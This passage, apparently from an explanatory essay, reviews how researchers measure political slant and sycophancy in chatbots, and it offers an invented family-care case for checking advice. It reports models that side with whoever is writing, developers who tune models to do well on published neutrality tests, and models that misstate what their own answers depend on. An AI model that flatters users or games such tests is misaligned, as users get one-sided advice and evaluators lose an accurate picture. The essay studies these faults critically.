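Two equally slanted replies can pass because the judge compares them only with each other. Suppose one user asks what research supports stricter gun laws and another asks what research supports looser ones. If the model gives each user five studies on their side and no contrary evidence, the pair passes, even though each user has seen only one side of the evidence. That suits someone who orders a persuasive essay, but it may not suit someone who asks about research. A sycophantic model could even get a perfect score by giving all users the answer that their wording suggests they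 want. The rate at which replies acknowledge opposing arguments is a partial check on this, but even the highest rate, Opus 4.1's, was below half.

A model can also score worse on a fairness test for being accurate. If the evidence on a topic mainly supports one side, honest summaries of the two sides' cases will differ in strength. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* cites studies in which models that focused on accuracy appeared biased because the facts favoured one side.

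Anthropic acknowledges that the test covers mainly American politics and only the first reply in a conversation. The test also gives every topic the same weight, so a model that was fair on 149 topics but failed every pair on abortion would lose less than one percentage point, although many users might care more about abortion than about most of the other topics.

### AI judges and training for the test

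Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged all the models, including itself. Anthropic compared its even-handedness verdicts with those of two other AI judges. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar test with human judges, agreement was only 85%.

These figures sound more impressive than they are, because judges who pass nearly everything will agree often by chance. If two judges each passed a random 90% of pairs, they would agree on

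0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of them. AI judges may also agree because they share a mistake, as Goldman's master and disciple do.

The judges did not always apply the same standard of even-handedness. In a check on 250 prompts, Anthropic found that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply only described the issue as complex and did not do what the user had asked. Claude rated such pairs as not even-handed. The two judges' results differed most for Llama 4, so its low score of 66% depends partly on which model judged it.

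Training can change the score greatly. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on partisan articles, and its score on Anthropic's pairs fell from 82.0% to 49.8%. When they labelled each article with its political slant during training, then asked for unbiased writing, the model scored 64.8%. They were trying to limit the harm from biased data, but a developer could also train a model to score higher, since Anthropic has published the prompts and the judge's instructions. Harris and colleagues warn that their judge, a Claude model, may have given higher scores to text in the style of the Claude model that wrote the training articles.

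*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies have tuned their models to do well on neutrality tests. This isn't necessarily cheating, because a model trained to treat two sides alike may really do so. But the training may not carry over to situations the tests leave out, such as the tenth message of a heated conversation.

Scores have since risen close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models gives Claude Mythos 5.1 an even-handedness score of 98.3% without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Mythos 5.1 improved by treating opposing sides more alike when asked for funny political stories or persuasion. A Claude model still judged the answers. With scores this high, the test can no longer show much difference between models.

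In October 2025, OpenAI published its own test, with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI judge checks the replies for faults such as dismissing the user's view, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Axios reported that OpenAI found GPT-5 less politically biased than any of its earlier models. The range of wording is a strength, because Stray and colleagues found that people approved less of replies to politically charged questions than of replies to neutral ones.

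Stray and colleagues criticise the tests from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic for placing every dispute on a single American liberal-to-conservative scale and for relying on AI judges instead of asking people. They also call the companies' methods opaque, which is unfair to Anthropic, since anyone can download and rerun its test.

### Would supporters recognise their own view?

Both sides may reject a reply as a statement of their views, even if an AI judge finds that the model has treated them equally. The economist Caplan (2011) proposed a test for this, now known as the ideological Turing test, during an argument with Paul Krugman, a liberal economist. In the passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion (2014), Caplan would join five randomly chosen liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman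 would do the same among five libertarians. Readers who couldn't tell the difference would pick the impostor about one time in six.

*Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011) describes an informal attempt by a libertarian blogger to write as a liberal. More readers found the writing unconvincing than convincing. They knew the blogger's real politics, which made them suspicious. The blogger also suspected that the writing had too little aggressive rhetoric. If so, passing the test depends partly on sounding like the group. A model could pass by copying a side's slogans, or fail by stating its best arguments more calmly than its supporters do.

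Anthropic wants Claude to be able to pass the ideological Turing test, but its paired prompts can't show whether Claude does, because no conservatives or liberals judge the replies. Stray and colleagues came closer by having 7,434 Americans rate AI replies on 20 disputed issues, such as abortion and school vouchers. They took 200 questions from Reddit and collected five models' usual replies. They also had GPT-5.4 write three more replies to each question, one for each side and one with a short paragraph from both. Participants gave their own position on an issue, then rated a reply without knowing which model wrote it or what instructions it had. Ratings ran from 0 to 1, with 0.75 meaning "agree" with the statement "I approve of this AI response".

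| Reply | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| A paragraph from each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4's usual reply | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6's usual reply | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1's usual reply | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People on both sides generally approved of GPT-5.4's statements of their position. That is encouraging, but nobody compared the statements with ones written by real supporters, as a full ideological Turing test requires. The comparison matters because people can approve of a text they would never have written themselves.

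Stray and colleagues use these ratings to define neutrality. They first discard any reply if another has higher approval from one side and at least as much from the other. The most neutral of the remaining replies is the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. The gap alone is not enough, because Grok's usual reply has a gap of only 0.01, the same as the reply with a paragraph from each side, but both sides approved of it less. The reply with both paragraphs was the most neutral on 60% of the issues, compared with 15% for the runner-up.

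People's approval of these balanced replies was less than 10% lower on average than their approval of replies written for their own side, but on abortion the conservative side's approval fell by 26%. Some participants objected to any mention of the other side, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

Approval from both sides can't show whether a reply is true, since both may like a false claim that flatters them. Stray and colleagues limited this problem by choosing issues that depend mainly on values. However, they count only two sides' approval, so a reply can ignore people who hold a third position without losing any points.

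### How many reasonable views an answer contains

Other researchers measure how many views a reply includes. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model "Overton-pluralistic" if its reply covers the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable.

To find out what that range is, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked about 1,200 Americans to write short opinions on disputed questions, rate from 1 to 5 how well replies from eight models represented their perspective, and then vote on each other's opinions. People who voted alike formed a group, and each group counted as one view. A reply covered a view if the people who held it gave an average rating of at least 4. Coverage is then

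views covered ÷ views found.

One study found six views on gun control among its participants. A reply that represented only the people who wanted stricter laws and those who held one mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. These two groups made up about 66% of participants, so the reply would score 0.66 if each view were weighted by its number of supporters. The unweighted score counts a small minority's view as much as a popular one, but weighting reduces the penalty for leaving out a view that almost nobody holds.

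The eight models' average scores over 60 questions ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Counting a view as covered if any of the models represented it would raise the score to only 0.69. The scores are low partly because the standard is high. A reply that gives one sentence to each of six views might score 0 because all six groups feel only partly represented.

If a score counts only the number of views in a reply, a model can raise it by adding views that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should measure both how many views a reply covers and whether people hold them. The paper also recommends checking AI judges against people, particularly on views that the judges may not know well.

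Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that their AI judge reproduced the human ranking of models with a correlation of 0.88. But they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each comparison still came from people. The rank correlation between the judge's eight scores and the eight human scores is only about 0.26. The judge put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while people put it second from last. Some disagreement about the order is to be expected because the human scores were close together, but the judge is a poor substitute for asking people.

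*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models covered fewer views when the user revealed their own belief. Someone who states an opinion may therefore see less of the disagreement than someone who doesn't.

### How slanted people think the answers are

Researchers can also ask people whether a reply favours one party. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this in 2025 with 24 models and 30 political topics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared pairs of anonymous replies and made 180,126 judgements. Stanford's business school reports that people saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions.

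Republicans and Democrats agreed on the direction of the slant. People saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stray and colleagues found a slant in the same direction a year later in newer models from four of the five companies they tested. The exception was Grok, which leaned left on some issues and right on others. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also found that a simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, and made users more satisfied.

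Accurate information can seem partisan to people who dislike it, so perceived slant doesn't prove bias. An answer can also score low on slant without being good. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal may have no slant but gives the user no information about either side.

A reply can mention many views and still make one of them look best, while a short, cautious reply may favour nobody but leave most views out. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's participants ranked OpenAI's o4-mini as the second most slanted model, but when Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested models on some of the same questions, it covered more views than any other. Models that participants saw as less slanted tended to cover fewer views (correlation −0.41), though with only eight models this could easily be chance.

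### Checking replies against what parties said

An AI's description of a party's position can be checked against what the party says, even on questions with no agreed answer, such as whether immigration should fall. Before elections, the German voting guide Wahl-O-Mat and its Dutch counterpart StemWijzer publish each party's position on a list of policy statements, with its reasons. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, used this material from the two countries' 2025 elections. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash a passage about a party and asked for the party's position on an issue. They then changed the passage to see how the models responded to poor evidence.

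Three AI judges checked whether each reply was accurate, whether it praised, criticised or softened the party's view, and whether it was as confident as the evidence allowed. The average scores for the German election were:

| Evidence the models received | Average score |
|---|---|
| A clear statement of the party's position | 97% |
| No relevant passage | 86% |
| A vague passage | 85% |
| A clear passage and one that contradicts it | 80% |

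When passages contradicted each other, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the one that came first, so a voter would get a confident answer about a party whose real position was unclear. Claude mentioned both passages without covering either fully. Irrelevant extra passages hardly affected the scores.

When there was no relevant passage, GPT-5.4 always declined to give a position. Claude and Qwen usually included a warning that the evidence was missing but then often answered from memory. These answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. One reason to mark down even a correct answer that comes with a warning is that parties can change their positions after a model's training ends.

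The models also softened parties' language. For example, a model might report a demand to "throw out" certain migrants as support for "stricter return policies". The stance would be right, but the party's supporters might not recognise it, and its opponents might think it milder than it is. In the German test, the softening was strongest for the far-right AfD. It decreased when the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", which suggests that the names caused some of it.

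The evidence for softening is weaker than the evidence on contradictory passages. The judges disagreed about softening more than about any other sign of partiality, and the passages were AI rewrites that tended to make the original language stronger. Nobody compared the judges' verdicts with human ones. The test also covers only one party and one issue at a time, so it can't show whether a model would compare several parties fairly.

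### The same questions in 160 people's accounts

These tests mostly use a model that has no information about the person asking, but chatbots such as ChatGPT can use information from earlier conversations. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes an audit that tests whether ChatGPT and Grok adapt to AI-simulated users with different political personas. Princeton University researchers instead used real people's accounts, and reported the first results in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).

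In the last four days before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension. The extension used their accounts to ask ChatGPT about the candidates, the government, local election news and how to vote. It asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The repeats were necessary because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing has changed. Two AI judges from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing whether the memory was on.

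With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under 0.1 points on the judges' scale. The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

Two examples show how much single answers can differ from the average:

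| User and question | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| A Republican in Ohio who cares most about drug prices asks whom to vote for | −1.5 | 0 |
| A Democrat in Michigan who cares most about protecting democracy asks whom to vote for | 0 | −3, with a recommendation to vote for the Democrat |

Both answers moved towards the user's party, but this made the answer given to the Republican more balanced. So an answer that leans towards the user is not always less fair than the one it replaces.

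The results are preliminary, come from one chatbot, and rely on AI judges. The researchers didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's vote, and an average shift this small may have had little effect on most people. Still, the shift would have been hard to find without their design. Tests that send questions to a model outside anyone's account leave out the memory that caused it. Paired prompts would miss it too, because a model that leans equally towards Democrats and Republicans treats them alike.

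A user who sees one answer has even less chance of noticing. The slant of an answer has three parts:

slant = the model's usual slant + the shift from memory + chance variation.

A user can see at most an answer's overall lean, not what caused it. An answer that leans towards the Democrats might come from a model that always leans that way, from a memory of the user's politics, or from chance. Suppose that slants follow a bell curve and memory shifts the whole curve by 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. An answer with memory on would then lean further towards that party than an answer with memory off only about 53% of the time. To detect the shift at the usual threshold of two standard errors, someone would need about 800 separate answers with memory on and 800 with it off. The researchers needed fewer from each person because they combined 160 people's results and compared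 answers to the same question.

Users are also poor judges of a slant that matches their own views. In Stray and colleagues' study, people on average rated a reply that argued only for their own side as at least as fair as one that gave each side a paragraph.

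## What can a person do with only the answer in front of them?

The Princeton researchers needed 160 accounts and repeated questions to find a small slant in ChatGPT's answers. One person can't do that, but they can open a new chat, ask the question differently and compare the replies. This can expose large faults, such as a chatbot that agrees with whoever is typing.

In an invented example, Ruth's mother is 82, lives alone and fell twice last winter. Ruth lives ten minutes away and spends 15 hours a week on her mother's meals, shopping and appointments. Her brother Tom lives four hours away and visits once a month. Ruth wants their mother to move to a care home. Tom wants their mother to stay in her house with paid carers, and says Ruth is pushing her out. Ruth asks a chatbot whether she is being unreasonable, and it says she isn't.

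### Tell the story from the other side

Ruth starts a new chat, with memory off, and describes the quarrel as Tom would. She writes that his sister wants to put their mother in a home, that their mother told him at Christmas she wanted to stay in her house, and that he has offered to pay for carers. In both chats she asks who is at fault and allows four answers: the person writing, the other sibling, both or neither. If the chatbot blames Tom in the first chat and Ruth in the second, it may be siding with the writer.

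Chatbots rarely blame people who just tell their story, but they do so more often when they must choose a verdict from a list. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, four models blamed only the storyteller in 38% of verdicts when they had to choose from a list, and in 9% when they were given only the story.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats siding with both opponents as the clearest sign of excessive agreement, because it requires inconsistent moral judgements. The ELEPHANT benchmark tests for this with Reddit conflicts, each told from both sides, and models have sided with the writer both times in nearly half of them. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang found a rate of 66% for DeepSeek V3 and 49% for DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers.

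Wang also checked the AI-written retellings and found that 52% had lost important details. The measured rate fell by 13 percentage points when Wang used only the faithful versions. If Ruth is angry, she could easily make Tom sound selfish, and the chatbot may then blame him in both chats because of her description. Asking the chatbot to play Tom could also mislead her. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models that had to imagine being one party to a conflict tended to shift blame to the other.

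The verdict may change for a reason other than sycophancy, since Tom's version mentions a wish that Ruth left out. To check whether the wish caused the change, Ruth can write a third version that includes both siblings' facts and doesn't reveal which of them is asking.

### Change one detail

Ruth can also swap the sexes, so that a brother lives nearby and a sister lives far away. The verdict should stay the same. Then she can add a fact that should matter, for example that their mother, whose mind is clear, has asked to move. If the chatbot still gives the same advice to a sibling who opposes the move, it may be giving too little weight to the mother's wishes.

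Chance can make an irrelevant change look important. The four models in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* gave a different verdict about 8% of the time when nothing had changed. If that rate applied to Ruth's case, and she tried five irrelevant changes once each, the chance of at least one switch by luck would be

1 − 0.92⁵ = 34%.

Ruth should therefore ask the original question several times first. The conflicts on which a model gave different verdicts on the same question were also the ones on which small changes to the story most often reversed its verdict. When a model had first found nobody at fault, later changes altered the verdict 54% of the time, compared with 9% when it had blamed only the other person. If three identical questions get two different verdicts, she can treat the quarrel as a close call, whatever the chatbot's tone.

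Deciding which details should matter is harder. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists features that psychologists have found to change people's moral judgements, including how close the people involved are and how emotional the description is. Ruth may think the answer should depend on whether the woman is her mother or a neighbour, but not on a sad paragraph about the family piano. Someone with different values could disagree, so the test depends on the user's own moral judgement.

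### Ask what would reverse the advice

Ruth can ask the chatbot, "What fact would change your advice?" It might say that staying at home would be better if her mother understood the risk, still wanted to stay, and could have a carer at night. Ruth can then talk to her mother without Tom in the room and phone an agency about night care. She still can't check the advice as a whole, but she can look into the conditions that would change it.

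The chatbot may be wrong about what would change its own answer. Researchers test this by asking a model to alter an input so that its answer would change, such as by replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review, and then giving it the altered version. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) found that models sometimes struggled to produce such a change, and that when they did, their answer to the altered version often wasn't the one they had predicted. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) explains that the altered version needs to go in a new chat because a model that can see its first answer may be biased by it.

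Once Ruth knows that her mother wants to stay and that night care is available, she can ask the original question again in a new chat with both facts added. If the advice doesn't change, the chatbot was wrong about what its advice depended on. Her mother's wish is still a reason to reconsider, even if the chatbot's advice stays the same.

| Ruth's test | Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
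| Tell the story as Tom | The chatbot blames the same sibling both times | It isn't just siding with the writer, but it may be wrong |
| | It clears whoever is writing and blames the other | Neither verdict is worth much, unless a new fact explains the change |
| | It finds neither at fault both times | The answers agree, and the choice of care matters more than blame |
| Swap the brother and sister | The verdict stays the same | No sign that the siblings' sex affects it |
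| | The verdict changes, and does so again on repeats | It depends on something irrelevant |
| Add that the mother has asked to move | The advice moves towards the care home | It responds to her wishes |
| | The advice against moving stays the same | It may ignore her wishes or give them less weight than something else, so ask which |
| Ask what would reverse the advice, then look for that fact | The fact is true and the advice changes in a new chat | The advice depends on that fact |
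| | The fact is true and the advice doesn't change | The chatbot misdescribed its own advice |
| | The fact is false | The advice has survived one test |

### Ask without showing a preference

Ruth's first question clearly showed what she hoped to hear. She could have asked instead, "What are the main reasons for and against a care home for an 82-year-old who has fallen twice?" In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested how much such wording matters. They wrote 40 questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into statements of varying confidence. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to them all, and two AI judges scored the replies for sycophancy.

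Questions produced almost no sycophancy. Statements scored higher by 24 percentage points of the scale, and "I am convinced" produced more sycophancy than "I believe", which in turn produced more than a plain claim. The researchers then tried to reduce the sycophancy in replies to statements. In this table, lower estimates are better, and only the differences between them matter:

| What happened to the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
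|---|---|
| The model answered it directly | 1.13 |
| The model answered after an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model turned it into a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| Another model turned it into a question, and the answering model received only that | −0.55 |

The last method most resembles a person rewriting a message before sending it, because the answering model never receives the original opinion. Presenting the opinion as someone else's ("the user believes") helped only slightly, and less than telling the model not to be sycophantic. In its summary of the study, the UK AI Security Institute advises people to ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it.

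This advice may not be enough for a personal story. For *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,400 messages about romantic problems and found no systematic difference between questions, statements, conditionals and commands. What the user implied mattered more. "Should I stop feeling this way?" and "I don't have to stop feeling this way, right?" are both questions, but the second shows which answer the user wants. The two experiments are compatible because the questions in *Ask Don't Tell* were single neutral sentences, while someone who has just described a partner's faults has already revealed a preference. Ruth should therefore rewrite the story too.

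Asking "Are you sure?" isn't a good substitute. When users described a problem as a plain statement, GPT-5 Mini challenged them in 22% of its replies before that follow-up and 13% after it. Gemini 3 Flash's share hardly changed.

Neutral wording also matters for questions with known answers. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put 42,000 factual questions to 14 open models. The most damaging wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it cut accuracy from 57% to 28%. Some models may have taken this as a request to report the group's opinion, so the drop may overstate the problem. Claiming to be an expert made little difference, so users gain little by exaggerating or hiding their credentials.

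The tone of a prompt can matter more than any of this. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), one model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time when the prompt set a casual tone, 5% when it was neutral and 2% when it called for an expert. Other models and prompts may give different results, but users can easily try a formal tone. They can also start a new chat, since *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that access to earlier conversations often makes a model more sycophantic.

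Making a question neutral can remove facts the answer needs. If Ruth leaves out how far away Tom lives and how tired she is, she will get general advice that may not suit her family. She can keep those facts and remove her opinions of Tom and any sign of which answer she wants.

### Write down your own view first

Before opening a chat, Ruth could write two sentences about what she would do and why. The note will show her later whether the chatbot changed her mind, though she won't learn anything about the chatbot from it. People are bad at noticing when their minds have been changed, as the trolley experiment with ChatGPT showed.

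Writing first doesn't make anyone immune. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave their own estimate, saw an AI's, and then gave a final one. The researchers calculated how far each pathologist moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

A pathologist who begins at 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has given that estimate a weight of 0.5. The pathologists' average weight was 0.51. Averaging is the best way to combine two estimates that are equally accurate and have unrelated errors, so moving halfway isn't necessarily a mistake. But the pathologists gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were short of time, which suggests that haste, as well as the quality of the advice, influenced them.

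Writing first may also make people cling to their first idea. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that people often discount advice far from their initial judgement and more readily accept advice that fits what they already believe. Ruth wrote "care home" in her note, so she may welcome a reply that agrees and dismiss one that doesn't. She can reduce this risk by also writing down what would change her mind.

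The best evidence that reflection helps comes from a question with a known answer. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance on AI and made people's predictions of diabetes more accurate. Nobody can check Ruth's decision against a known answer, so it is less certain that reflection would improve it.

### Ask for reasons instead of a verdict

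Ruth can ask for the considerations on each side and the strongest case for each option. The reply may include something she hadn't thought of, such as how her mother would see her friends after a move. If Ruth asks only for the case against a care home, she reveals which way she leans.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of help makes people think harder. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites studies in which students wrote better and thought more critically when they dealt with opposing arguments. One participant in its own research wanted the option to see an AI's answer, "but not from the beginning".

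Thinking harder about an AI's answer doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people trusted an AI less when it asked them reflective questions (p = 0.032), but they thought its advice was about as accurate as before. Lower trust helps only if people lose more trust in bad advice than in good advice.

A reply can look balanced and still favor the user's side. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a model may leave out an uncomfortable concern, signal agreement through hedged language, or ask leading questions that steer people toward the conclusion they want. Ruth might receive six detailed reasons for the care home and one vague sentence about her mother's attachment to the house. She can compare this reply with the one she got when she wrote as Tom. A point that appears in only one of them may have been left out of the other.

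A model can also agree too readily by telling users that only they can decide. That is a reasonable reply if Ruth asks how much she should sacrifice for her mother, but a poor one if she asks whether her mother is safe alone after her last fall left her on the floor for five hours.

### Rely on it less when mistakes are costly

Selling the mother's house would be very hard to undo, so the family could first try a two-week stay in a care home or a month of night care. They should agree beforehand on what to watch, such as falls, sleep and what their mother says. Otherwise, each sibling may later point to whatever supports their own side. A trial can still mislead, since she might enjoy two weeks as a holiday but hate living there, or dislike the first fortnight and later settle in.

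People in the UK trial of personal advice didn't seem to become more careful when more was at stake. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested the effect of stakes more directly in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose an AI model that nearly always answered them incorrectly. Participants could always decline to answer.

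In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 for each wrong one. Those with access to an AI asked it for help on an average of 4.9 of the six questions and got 17% right. Participants who had the AI but no money at stake asked for help on 5.4 questions and got 10% right. People without the AI got 33% right with money at stake and 28% without. The stakes therefore made people more careful with the AI, but they still did worse than people who didn't have it.

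Telling a chatbot that a decision is important doesn't replace the user's own caution. Seo and colleagues found that adding "Your response will be used for a very important project", or saying that the user had already submitted an answer, changed accuracy by at most four percentage points compared with low-stakes versions.

### Ask someone who knows you, or wait

A friend who has known the family for twenty years can correct Ruth's account, but the chatbot can't. The friend may remember that three years ago Tom offered to take their mother in, or notice that Ruth is exhausted and mainly wants permission to stop. Their mother's doctor may know whether the falls came from a medicine that could be changed. Their mother has the most at stake, and neither sibling has yet said much about what she wants.

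Friends can flatter too, and even the strangers who gave advice in the donation experiment rarely challenged anyone openly. Ruth should choose someone who doesn't depend on her goodwill and ask them what she has got wrong, rather than whether she is right.

A person can also decide that they don't know yet. This becomes harder once an AI has supplied an answer. In the first film experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. In a replication, the shares were 44% and 3%. Among people with AI, money at stake and reminders before each question raised the share of questions declined only from 2% to 8%. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI raised confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake.

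The researchers designed the questions so that the AI would fail, and people who had found chatbots good at trivia had some reason to trust it. So the results don't show how often AI misleads people in daily life. In the study, though, people became more confident without becoming better informed, and a fluent AI verdict on a family quarrel could have the same effect.

If Ruth and Tom postpone the decision, their mother remains alone in the house and could fall again. They can make waiting safer by arranging temporary care and setting a date to decide.

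### Using advice without deferring to it

Even if the chatbot passes all of Ruth's tests, a sceptic would say she still shouldn't defer to it. The tests can expose faults, but they can't establish a record of good decisions about mothers and care homes, because nobody has scored such decisions. A chatbot that always puts safety above independence could give both siblings the same verdict, ignore irrelevant details, respond to new medical facts and still recommend a life their mother would hate.

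The sceptic objects to a strong form of deference, which *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes as the "pre-emption thesis": a trusted authority's view replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* considers a version of this thesis for AI and rejects it. Lange argues that the usual objections to authorities, such as uncritical trust and entrenched mistakes, are more serious for AI because its workings are opaque, its authority reinforces itself and its errors are hard to spot. He thinks an AI's output should count as one reason among others. That view is most plausible for systems that have proved reliable, and no one can yet show that AI is reliable when it gives advice about family quarrels.

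Ruth can benefit from the reply without giving its verdict any weight. If she reads that she has never asked her mother what she wants, she can see at once that this is true and that it matters. If she reads that people with failing memory find moving harder, she can ask the doctor. These reasons are useful regardless of the adviser's authority, as was the colleague's joke that led a biologist to find her own mistake.

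One objection is that people don't separate verdicts from reasons. In the experiments on moral advice, a recommendation influenced people whether or not it came with an argument. Asking for considerations without a verdict removes the most obvious source of this influence, but the chatbot's choice of facts can still steer her. Having both siblings ask, or asking once from each side, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

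A second objection is that Ruth has no time to check every fact, so she will take some on trust, such as the usual cost of night care. But trusting the answer about a price is very different from trusting it about whether her mother's safety matters more than her mother's wish to stay at home. An agency can confirm the price before anyone signs a contract, and her mother can speak for herself about the wish.

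The sceptic is therefore right about verdicts, but the advice can still be useful. Ruth can test whether she is deferring by trying to explain her decision to Tom without mentioning the chatbot. If she can give reasons that she has checked or recognises as her own, the decision is hers, and Tom can respond to them. If her best argument is that the chatbot agreed with her, she has given him no reason to agree, particularly if he has asked a chatbot too.
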